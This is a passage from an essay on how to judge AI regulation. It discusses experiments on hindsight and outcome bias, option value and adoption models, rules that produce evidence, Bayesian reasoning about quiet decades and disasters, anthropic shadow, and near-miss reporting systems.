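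One group of students heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood. The other group heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against hiring anyone and a flood had damaged a bakery. The students at the trial were told to estimate the probability of a flood from the information available when the city made its decision.

At the hearing, 24% of the students (6 of 25) wanted the city to hire someone. At the trial, 57% (29 of 51) found the city liable for not hiring someone. For about half of the trial group, the judge added a warning about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The warning had no detectable effect. 56% of the students who heard it found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not.

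The experiment shows that the groups disagreed, but not which of them was right. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate a danger until it happens, in which case the students at the hearing were too complacent. One witness said the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge, so a reasonable person might have put the risk a little above or below 10%. This matters for the foresight standard because a government's advisers, too, may have been unreasonable to dismiss a risk beforehand.

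### Judging the decision when the odds are known

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate the same decision higher when it turns out well. It can appear even when people know the exact odds. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One decision concerned a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A heart operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor chose to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it killed him.

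The students rated both versions, with other cases in between. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the bias look smaller. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect the ratings. One was unsure and seven said no, but those seven had still rated successful decisions higher.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 online participants, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. In both studies the outcome made more difference when the doctor took the decision than when the patient did:

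| Who decided | Study | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Doctor | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Like the doctor, governments take risks on behalf of other people, so they may also be judged more harshly when a risk goes wrong.

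Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of the online participants thought that outcomes should count. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). A supporter of the results standard could say that these people were applying their own standard correctly and so were not biased. But that would not explain the responses of the 44 participants who said outcomes should definitely or probably not count. Their average rating was still higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). With so few people, the size of the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that people can believe in the foresight standard and still not follow it.

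In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man takes a guaranteed $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 on average if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if they learned that it would have paid $300. Citizens of a restrictive country who watch a permissive neighbour prosper may likewise think less of their own government's caution.

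The other experiment comes closer to an election, because the subjects had to say whether they would let someone else decide for them. They imagined a fellow student choosing between two decks of cards, one half red and the other with an unknown mix. If the student drew a red card, the student and the subject would each get $20. In one version the student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made more sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had few reds, than after a red one. But subjects preferred the student who switched after a red card and won again to the one who switched after a black card and lost again. After two wins, 13 of 29 subjects became more willing to let the student decide and only one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

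### Commissions and voters

Baron and Hershey remark that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. So a reckless AI policy that happens to cause no harm may never be seriously examined, while a careful one that ends in an accident will be. The commissioners will also know about the accident when they start, and Kamin and Rachlinski's results suggest that reminding them to be fair may not help much.

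This could distort later policy. Kamin and Rachlinski argue that people who expect to be judged harshly in hindsight will spend more on safety than the costs and benefits justify. Officials who expect to face a commission might do the same. After a decade without a disaster, the bias could instead make sensible precautions look unnecessary, although the drawbridge experiment did not test this.

These experiments don't show how strongly the biases affect real commissions and elections. The subjects in the medical experiments knew everything relevant that the doctor knew, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the decision, but voters know much less than their government, and for them a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision. The subjects also worked alone and quickly, while a commission has months, thousands of documents and witnesses who contradict one another. In 1995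 Kamin and Rachlinski noted that nobody yet knew how group discussion affects hindsight bias. Aiyer and colleagues tested a single story and had no group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so their experiment cannot show whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both. None of the experiments involved party loyalty, or a disaster in which the people judging had lost something themselves.

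Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Aiyer and colleagues cite research on basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it. They also cite work suggesting that outcome bias is weaker in more senior people, which is mildly encouraging for commissions. We can reasonably expect these biases in judgements of AI policy, but not the same percentages as in the drawbridge experiment (24% and 57%).

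### Finding out what a government knew

A practical weakness of the foresight standard is that the people being judged usually control the records. Ministers have an incentive to say after a disaster that no warning reached them, and they can claim after a success that they foresaw it. Baron and Hershey sensibly advise relying more on outcomes when officials may be lying, which counts against a pure foresight standard.

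The best remedy is a dated public record. On the day a government adopts a policy, it could publish the evidence it relied on, the options it rejected and why, and its rough odds for the main dangers. Nobody could then rewrite those odds after the event, and later judges would not have to guess them from the result. Some evidence about AI is too sensitive to publish, but an independent auditor could hold a sealed copy. Officials might write these records mainly to protect themselves, but even a self-serving record commits them to something others can check.

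A government judged only on what its records show it knew has a reason not to find out more. The foresight standard therefore has to count evidence that was *available*, including evidence the government never asked for. Similarly, Kamin and Rachlinski explain that courts in negligence cases ask what the defendant should have known at the time.

It then matters whose evidence counts. Kolodny and MacFarlane vary the miners case by adding an adviser who does not know where the miners are but understands the water better than the rescuers do. The rescuers' evidence supports blocking neither shaft. The adviser's supports blocking shaft A, because the adviser can see that only this is sure to save nine and that blocking neither might drown all ten. If the miners are in shaft B, the full facts support blocking B. A minister, the ministry's scientists and an AI developer can also have evidence that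 supports different choices. A fair rule would hold the government responsible for whatever it could have learned in time by asking, and the developer for what it concealed.

Another objection is that a careful process can start from bad beliefs. Suppose ministers are convinced that people will never lose control of an AI system. They commission a thorough study of costs and benefits that, on their instructions, puts the chance of losing control at zero, and every later step is correct. A policy based on that study would pass the foresight standard if the standard judged policies by their makers' beliefs.

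On Zimmerman's account, as Smith explains it, the probability that matters is the degree of belief that a person's evidence warrants, whatever the person believes. If Jill had a hunch that drug A was safe, prescribing it would fit her beliefs but still be a bad decision. Ministers make the same mistake when they assume without evidence that a probability is zero.

Someone outside the ministry should check what the evidence warrants. Independent scientists could review it and publish their own probability estimates before the policy takes effect, so that hindsight bias cannot affect their judgment. Legal scholars have suggested splitting trials so that jurors judge a precaution before they learn about the accident, but Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that courts could keep the accident secret, and nobody could hide a major AI disaster from a commission.

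Where no such review exists, a commission could at least write down specific reasons why events might have turned out differently. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies in which doing this reduced hindsight bias, though it did not remove it. In their own study, they only asked students to think about other outcomes, not to write down reasons, which may be why their warning failed.

Outside reviewers will sometimes disagree so widely about AI that a restrictive policy and a permissive one are both reasonable, and the foresight standard then cannot rank them. The reviewers can also all be wrong. A government that followed their mistaken consensus made a defensible choice, but it could keep making that choice for years, with good records and favourable reviews, until someone noticed the mistake.

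## The case for judging by how well a regime learns

Supporters of the learning standard care most about how a country discovers its mistakes, including those that its government and advisers all share. They also want the country to keep enough options open to correct those mistakes.

People can apply this standard much sooner than the results standard. Within a year or two of a law taking effect, anyone can check whether companies are reporting incidents and whether officials have changed anything in response. The standard also gives a government facing the evidence dilemma a better option than guessing whether to act early or wait for proof.

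### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government has to decide whether to let a company release a new AI model. There is a 90% chance that the model is harmless and the country would gain 10 units from its release, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and the country would lose 90. Releasing it now has an expected value of (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 90) = 0. The government could instead wait a year for tests. Waiting would lose the country 4 units, but the tests would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, so the government would release it only if it was harmless.

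| Choice | If the model is harmless (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 10 | −90 | 0 |
| Wait and find out | 6 | −4 | 5 |
| Release now, withdraw if dangerous | 10 | −20 | 7 |

Waiting is better than an irrevocable release because the government knows more when it commits itself. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced a version called *quasi-option value*. They considered land that nobody could restore after development, where information about the effects would arrive later.

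The quasi-option value in the example is the difference in average outcome between two governments that both wait a year, when only one of them learns the truth. The one that learns it ends up with 5 units on average. The other loses 4 units by waiting and then faces the original gamble, which is worth 0, so it averages −4. The information is therefore worth 9 units.

Information can be valuable and still not justify the delay needed to get it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected a critic who had confused the value of learning with the net benefit of waiting. If a year's delay meant losing 12 units, the information would still be worth 9, but the government would do better to release the model at once or abandon it. Delay also has option value only if someone can learn something in the meantime. The OECD adds that a policy's costs can be irreversible too, as when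 a company buys equipment with only one use. A strict rule can therefore close off options, as a hasty release can.

The table's last row shows what happens if the government can withdraw a dangerous model quickly enough to limit the loss to 20. Releasing now is then worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 20) = 7, which is better than waiting. The two plans are equally good when the loss from a bad release is 40. A country that can undo its mistakes before they do much harm can therefore be more permissive.

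### Learning from use and learning in the lab

In the example, the government learns about the model by testing it before release, but sometimes people can learn only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann drew this distinction with two examples from conservation. Biologists can find out whether a region's plants have medical uses without developing the land, but finding out whether there is oil off the California coast requires drilling. When only development produces the information, the case for some development is stronger. How much to develop depends on how quickly the information comes, and one exploratory well may be enough.

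Economists disagree about which kind of learning AI involves. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people learn about AI's harms mainly by using it. In his model, a government chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The government initially believes that AI is harmful with probability *µ*. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm, and full adoption reveals for certain whether AI is harmful.

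If the government can reverse its decision, adopting AI fully at the start is worth

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

where *δ* is the weight it gives to the second period. The last term contains no damage because the government gives up AI if it proves harmful. Take a benefit of 10 and damage of 100, which match the earlier example, and count both periods equally. With a 15% chance of harm, the government expects to lose 5 units in the first period and gain 8.5 in the second, so it should adopt AI despite expecting a loss at first. With a 25% chance of harm, the lesson costs more than it is worth.

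If adoption is irreversible, the government must keep whatever it adopted in the first period, even after learning that it is harmful. A government inclined to adopt AI should then hold some of it back, so that it can still choose when the evidence comes in. With a 10% chance of harm and the same benefit and damage, it does best to adopt about half. A mildly pessimistic government may also do better to adopt a little than nothing, since it can't otherwise find out that it was too pessimistic.

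Gans compares all this with *lab learning*, in which evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses AI. His results show how the chance to learn changes the best level of adoption in the first period:

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt more | Adopt less if optimistic, more if pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Adopt less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

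Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion. In their model, many sectors of an economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. They suggest that schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm students. The damage grows with the technology's abilities.

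People in this model learn simply by watching time pass. If *µ* is the chance that a disaster is coming and *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, then each quiet year lowers *µ* according to Bayes' rule:

dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ)

In the paper's illustration, *µ* starts at 20%, and any disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 quiet years *µ* has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. Half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The best policy starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. If the new technology raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%, adoption should take about 40 years to reach every sector.

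If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. It does more damage when people misuse it, and when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of the total. In sectors where the damage would be small compared with output, a better technology should spread faster.

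Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and that the true values are very uncertain, so these figures are not a reliable timetable. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Acemoglu and Lensman's most important assumption is that learning does not depend on use. They defend it as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but accept that early use might teach people more or add to the risk. Gans replies that this assumption is the reason they recommend delay.

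Neither approach fits every harm. Effects on schooling or jobs show up mainly in use, and governments can often respond to them over several years. Gans points out that lab tests miss harms that depend on how people react, as when a social media algorithm looks harmless at first but changes people's behaviour once it is widespread. But testers can check before release whether a model can help with cyberattacks, and that ability may be hard to take back. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) treat research itself as irreversible, because people who have learnt how to build a bomb will always know how.

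Bengio and colleagues found that tests before release are unreliable. In the hardest cases, developers may therefore have to learn from use even though a mistake would be permanent.

A supporter of the learning standard would want a regime to allow quick adoption where use teaches people a lot and mistakes are easy to undo, and to slow it down elsewhere, so they wouldn't grade a country on its overall strictness. Acemoglu and Lensman describe one way to do this, a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and makes high-risk ones wait. They think their results support the EU's approach of setting different rules for different levels of risk, provided that lawmakers update the rules as they learn. They also show why governments can't leave the timing to companies, which adopt too early when other people bear part of the damage.

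Gans adds that keeping options open can mean paying for alternatives. Military needs, for example, shaped the early choice of nuclear reactor designs, and safer or more efficient ones lost out. If today's main approach to building AI proved harmful, a regulator could steer companies towards another only if someone had already developed it, so Gans suggests funding neglected approaches now.

### Rules that produce evidence

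*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 paper by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that the demand for evidence is itself a reason to regulate. It distinguishes *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from *process* rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. The paper calls for process rules first because they produce the missing evidence.

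Their historical evidence comes from industries that asked for more proof. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and his co-authors print these statements beside one from the 2024 letter against California's SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

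The resemblance proves little by itself, because honest sceptics use the same words. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas experts still disagree about the gravest risks from AI. But the precedents suggest a fair test of sincerity. People who say they need more evidence before supporting restrictions should welcome rules that would produce that evidence.

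The paper sets out 15 such goals. They include creating an institute to study AI and requiring developers to register their most advanced systems. Developers would have to document each system's purpose, its risks, an independent assessment of those risks and their plans for reducing them. They would also report on monitoring after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures. The remaining goals are to publish redacted versions of these documents, let courts compare different developers' documents, label AI-made content, protect whistleblowers and make developers report serious incidents.

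Compulsory documents matter because companies otherwise have a reason not to write things down. Lawyers commonly warn them that an engineer's email about a possible danger may help an opponent in court. If every developer has to keep similar records, one that records very little will look careless beside its competitors.

The authors then checked seven jurisdictions against the list in February 2025. Counting their entries gives these totals:

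| Jurisdiction | In place | Partly in place | Only proposed, in full or part | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

None of them let courts compare developers' documents. The American row is now partly out of date, because the count covered federal policy and several states have since acted. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, California, New York and Illinois have passed complementary AI laws, and in June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, proposed a draft bill that would apply a similar regime nationwide.

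The EU's lead is large, but the count gives every goal equal weight and gives a law on paper the same credit as one that works. It is also slightly biased towards restrictive regimes, since a country that leaves developers alone will have few duties to count. Still, nearly all the goals are compatible with letting companies release whatever they like, so a permissive country could score well.

### Preparing to regulate

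*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) offers a strategy for governments that do not yet want to choose between strict and loose rules. Under this strategy, a government avoids heavy regulation for now and builds its ability to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock assume that within ten years AI may transform society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what form its benefits and dangers would take. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build.

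They concede to people who would leave AI to the market that governments often regulate new technologies badly. They think excessive rules on nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to national security, governments will regulate it whatever libertarians prefer, and an unprepared government is likely to do so clumsily and too harshly. People who want light regulation therefore have a reason to want capable regulators.

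They reply to advocates of precaution that a strict demand for proof of safety would block every revolutionary technology and ignore the harm the rule itself does. Restrictions in democracies might not prevent a catastrophe if authoritarian states carried on, and powerful AI might itself avert a pandemic or a nuclear war. They also doubt that lawmakers can see far enough ahead. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

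Many of their proposals overlap with the 15 goals, including reports to government, audits and protection for whistleblowers. They would also have governments test models, share findings with allies, help companies guard their models against theft and hire far more experts, perhaps with a reserve corps for emergencies. They want governments to spend almost without limit on this work, arguing that even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would justify the cost. That argument is too hasty, because a small chance of an enormous benefit can justify almost any expense, and they are rightly wary when advocates of precaution reason the same way about enormous harms.

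They are more convincing on rules that officials can revise. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base version had apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, whereas a regulator with the power to define which models the law covered could have changed it much faster.

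Loose rules can be hard to revise too. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock opposed the proposal partly because Congress passes so few laws (27 in 2023) that it would probably have struggled to reverse a mistake. The proposal would have made the United States more permissive and less able to learn.

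### Activity, behaviour and outcomes

Applying the learning standard requires a way to tell a regime that learns from one that only produces paperwork. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has suggested measuring regulation at three levels, which *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* applies to AI. *Activity* is the rules a government adopts and the resources it uses, *behaviour* is how far companies comply, and *outcomes* are changes in the problem the rules are meant to address. For a rule on reporting incidents, these would be the staff who read the reports, the share of incidents that companies report and the number of serious accidents.

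Most comparisons of AI regimes measure only activity. Georgetown University's catalogue lists more than 950 documents on AI governance, and an index by the consultancy Oxford Insights rates 195 governments on how ready they are for AI, not on what their policies achieve. The list of 15 goals also measures activity, and it can mislead. Britain met only one goal, by having an AI institute, but Winter and Bullock call that institute world-leading and say it has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart. The EU met nine, but its unit for evaluating models was still small when enforcement began.

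Coglianese thinks the best indicators almost always measure the problem a rule is supposed to solve. This poses a problem for the learning standard, because it seems to lead back to judging by results. He also warns, in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014), that identifying what a particular procedure has achieved takes careful research.

A supporter could answer that the problem here is uncorrected error, which people can observe long before they know how AI turned out. Reviewers could record when the first sign of a mistake reached the regulator, when officials accepted that the rule was wrong and when they changed it. A country that took three months to correct a bad threshold learned better than one that took three years, whether the threshold was too strict or too loose. But speed alone is a poor measure, since a government that changed its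 rules after every alarming headline would appear to learn very well. Somebody also has to judge whether each change improved the rules.

### When learning is not enough

Governments can collect evidence instead of acting on it. If they were judged by whether they gathered reports, they would have scored well during the long delay over tobacco. In the example of the new model, waiting is worth 5 units only because the government refuses to release a model that proves dangerous. If there were an even chance that it would give in and release the model anyway, waiting would be worth 0.5. If it were certain to give in, waiting would be worth −4, and the tests would be a waste of money.

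The opposite worry is that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and his co-authors reply that this will happen only if the evidence persuades policymakers. But policymakers who would rather not act may be very hard to persuade. Winter and Bullock mention a partial remedy, rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a legislature could decide now that developers must suspend any model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon in a controlled test. That would settle the response before anyone knew which company would suffer. A later government could still repeal the rule, but it would have to do so openly.

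A government may also build an expert agency and never use it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a regulator is idle because it is timid or because nothing has gone wrong. Fire services face a similar problem and run drills. An AI regulator could stage a false report of a dangerous model and time how long its staff took to restrict access.

Winter and Bullock worry more that governments will use their new powers too readily, or against political opponents, so they leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals. Yet they acknowledge that the classic catastrophes, such as losing control of a superintelligent system, call for quick, decisive executive action. A country that followed their advice might therefore be good at spotting such a danger but slow to stop it. Winter and Bullock accept that substantive rules could become necessary if severe dangers appear. Bullock (2026) also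 grants that people confident that strict rules would do more good than harm will think the strategy does not go far enough. One reader commented that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option.

Some harms happen too quickly for a government to decide what to do. Releasing the model now is better than waiting only if the government can stop a bad release before the loss reaches 40 units, so a regime that takes a year to learn is of little use against a harm that spreads in a week. Even if P, the permissive country in the earlier example, had the best incident reporting in the world, it would still lose 100 units in its first disaster. An honest inquiry and excellent new rules would still leave it worse off than if the disaster had never happened.

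The learning standard therefore requires a government to judge beforehand which mistakes it could survive and undo. For the rest, it has to learn from tests, near misses and other countries' accidents. If it learns too little from those, it can rely only on forecasts.

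## How much an outcome reveals about a policy

Ten years without an AI disaster is much weaker evidence that a government's policy was safe than most people would expect. The government will probably cite it to claim that the policy was safe, and both sides of the debate about results need to know how weak that evidence is.

### Two countries after one decade

In the invented example, permissive P has a 10% chance of disaster and restrictive R has a 2% chance. R made the better bet, with an expected value of 2 against P's 0. Someone who compares the countries after ten years will find one of four situations:

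| What happened | Chance | P's result | R's result | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 88.2% | 10 | 4 | P |
| Disaster in P only | 9.8% | −90 | 4 | R |
| Disaster in R only | 1.8% | 10 | −96 | P |
| Disaster in both | 0.2% | −90 | −96 | P |

P does better about 90% of the time, so a person who applies the results standard after one decade will usually rank P's policy first, even though it is the worse bet. An objectivist can accept this and still say that P usually chose rightly, because P usually ended up richer. But a third country that copies P's policy faces the same odds and may be less lucky than P was.

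A longer record helps, but slowly. Suppose both countries keep their policies and face the same chances in every decade. After 50 years, there is still a 62% chance that P is ahead in total, and after a century the chance is 42%. Hardly any law stays the same for a century, and AI will certainly change in that time.

### Why quiet teaches little and disaster teaches a lot

So far, both governments have known their odds. Suppose instead that nobody knows P's odds. Its risk of disaster is either 1% or 10% per decade, and people think the two equally likely. Then a decade passes without a disaster.

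Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by how strongly each hypothesis predicted what happened. A quiet decade had a 99% chance if the risk was low and a 90% chance if it was high. The odds in favour of low risk therefore go from 1 to 1 up to 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1, and its probability rises from 50% to only about 52%. Each further quiet decade multiplies the odds by 1.1 again. Being 95% sure requires odds of 19 to 1, so the number of quiet decades *n* has to satisfy

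1.1ⁿ ≥ 19

which takes 31 decades. If a disaster happens in the first decade instead, the odds shift by a factor of ten the other way, because a disaster was ten times as likely under the high-risk hypothesis. The probability of high risk jumps from 50% to about 91%, and it would take about 24 quiet decades to bring it back down to even.

People learn little from the quiet decade because it was likely under both hypotheses. Wittlin's test for evidence in court works the same way. The rarer disasters are, the less a quiet decade reveals compared with a disaster. If the two possible risks were 0.1% and 1% per decade, someone starting from even odds would need more than 300 quiet decades to become 95% confident in the lower risk, while one disaster would multiply the odds of the higher risk by ten.

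P's policy is a better bet than R's as long as its risk is below 8%. If the two possible risks are equally likely, they average 5.5%, which makes P's policy worth 4.5 units against R's 2. A quiet decade raises the value of P's policy to 4.7, so P should still keep it. A disaster cuts that value to 0.8, and P should then switch to R's policy. Voters who turn against a policy after a single disaster may therefore be reasoning well, but they would be mistaken to give ten quiet years the same weight.

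A disaster wouldn't prove the high-risk hypothesis, though. If people had good grounds for giving it only a 1% chance at the start, a disaster would raise that to about 9%. And years without a disaster can be stronger evidence than they are here if the feared disaster would have come soon. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, 20 such years more than halve the chance that one is coming. Anyone who confidently predicts a catastrophe within three years should change their mind a good deal if none has happened by then.

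All these calculations depend on the risk staying the same. But AI systems keep getting more capable, so a decade without a disaster from weak systems is poor evidence about the risk from strong ones.

### When prevention works

R has a different problem, because its citizens can't tell whether a quiet decade is due to its strict rules. Suppose the rules cut the risk of disaster from 10% to 2%. Out of 100 such decades, 90 would have been quiet anyway, 8 are quiet because of the rules and 2 end in disaster. After a quiet decade, a critic who says that the rules prevented nothing will be right in about 92% of cases. The rules are still worth having, since they reduce growth by 6 units but prevent an average loss of 8.

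People had this argument about the Year 2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900 and get ages, debts or expiry dates wrong. By common estimates, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing these programs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many of the people who had done the repairs took this as proof that they had succeeded, while many others concluded that the money had been wasted.

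The sceptics' best evidence was that countries such as Italy and Russia had done much less and had little more trouble. Defenders replied that these countries depended less on old, custom-written software and benefited from repairs that suppliers elsewhere had already made. Such differences often complicate comparisons between countries. Defenders could also point to programs that nobody had fixed in time. One in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 women received incorrect Down's syndrome screening results.

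I think both sides had a point.

The Y2K faults were real, but that doesn't show that repairing all of them in advance was worth the cost, since a shop can correct a wrongly dated receipt afterwards. The quiet New Year didn't show whether it was worth it either. Tests could provide some of the answer, because anyone with an unrepaired copy of a program could set the clock forward and watch what happened. An AI regulator that keeps a model off the market could likewise keep testing an isolated copy, to find out later whether the ban had prevented any harm. This would work better for a model that can write computer viruses than for one whose harm depends on how millions of people use it.

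### When nobody would be left to judge

Some people fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, and nobody would be left to look back on it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that being unable to observe such outcomes distorts estimates of risk. They write mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Scientists estimate the chance of these disasters partly from how often they have happened, but only a species that has survived can count them. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of histories that would have left nobody to observe them.

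In their simplest model, a disaster strikes in a given period with probability *p*, and humans survive it with probability *q*. If humans are still there afterwards, the probability that the disaster happened is

pq / (1 − p + pq)

With *p* at 50% and *q* at 10%, this comes to 1 in 11, so the true chance is 5.5 times the estimate based on the survivors' history. The gap grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. For events certain to wipe out humanity, Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

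They use this against a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years, and both are still here. They think this is no evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to discuss it if the Earth had been destroyed. By the same reasoning, a country's survival under a permissive AI regime would be no evidence that the regime carried little risk of extinction, so even the small update from 50% to 52% would be a mistake.

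*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that survival does count as evidence about risk. The formula is correct, but it gives the number of disasters to expect in the survivors' past when *p* is already known. People estimating a risk know the past and want to find *p*. If every period brought a 50% chance of a disaster that kills everyone nine times out of ten, humanity would have about a 0.25% chance of surviving ten periods. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 11, it would have about a 43% chance. Surviving ten periods is therefore good evidence for the lower chance of disaster.

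Thomas finds that the observed frequency of past disasters is a fair estimate of the true rate if the record is long enough, because two effects cancel out. Given that people have survived, the observed frequency suggests a higher true rate. But their survival also suggests that the rate is low. Thomas thinks earlier writers noticed the first effect and neglected the second.

He supports this with a story about Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. If a volcano had killed everyone on Earth, Jill would have survived to record it, so she can treat the Earth's survival as evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on volcanoes. Jack should therefore reach the same conclusion.

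Selection does mislead people in other cases. In one of Thomas's examples, David seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, since he could have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had picked ten people on the diet at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

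The reply depends on a disputed choice in *anthropics*, the study of how to reason from one's own existence and place in the world. Volcanoes affect how many people ever live, and on some views, learning which person you are should make you think it more likely that fewer people will ever live. That could upset Jill's reasoning as well as Jack's. Thomas holds that people should match their beliefs to the known chances in ordinary situations, and give little weight to what they would believe if they had no idea who they were. This seems sensible, because otherwise the odds on a coin toss could depend on how the toss would affect the future population, but it is a philosophical commitment that not everyone shares.

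If Thomas is right, a record without disasters should get its full weight under Bayes' rule. For AI, that weight is still very small, because people have had advanced AI for only a few years, while the collider argument draws on billions of years of cosmic rays. A researcher who started with today's richest permissive countries and found no disasters in their past would still be repeating David's mistake.

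The reply also leaves a practical problem, because judging by results can never correct a policy whose only bad result is extinction. People learn far more from an ordinary disaster than from decades without one, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. A civilisation that ran a 10% risk of extinction every decade would reasonably grow slightly more confident each time it survived, so it would be most confident just before it died out.

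### Counting near misses

Defenders of the results standard can reasonably reply that, in less extreme cases, people can count smaller events instead of waiting for disasters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a *near miss* as an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are usually much more common than disasters, so people can learn from them much faster.

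Suppose there are 100 near misses for every disaster, whatever P's true risk is. P should then have about one near miss per decade if its risk is 1%, and about ten if its risk is 10%. If near misses happen at random, each year without one multiplies the odds in favour of the lower risk by about 2.5. Someone who started at even odds would be 95% sure of the lower risk after a little over three years without a near miss, compared with 310 years without a disaster.

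Aviation has studied near misses for decades. Since 1976, NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* has collected accounts of close calls and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and anyone else who wants to report one. It now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has had over 2.3 million in total, according to its bulletin, *CALLBACK*. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and people who have broken a rule have a good reason to do it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that they can gain immunity by sending in a written report within ten days, if they meet other conditions, such as having no violation on record from the previous five years. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) says that international aviation rules also require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame.

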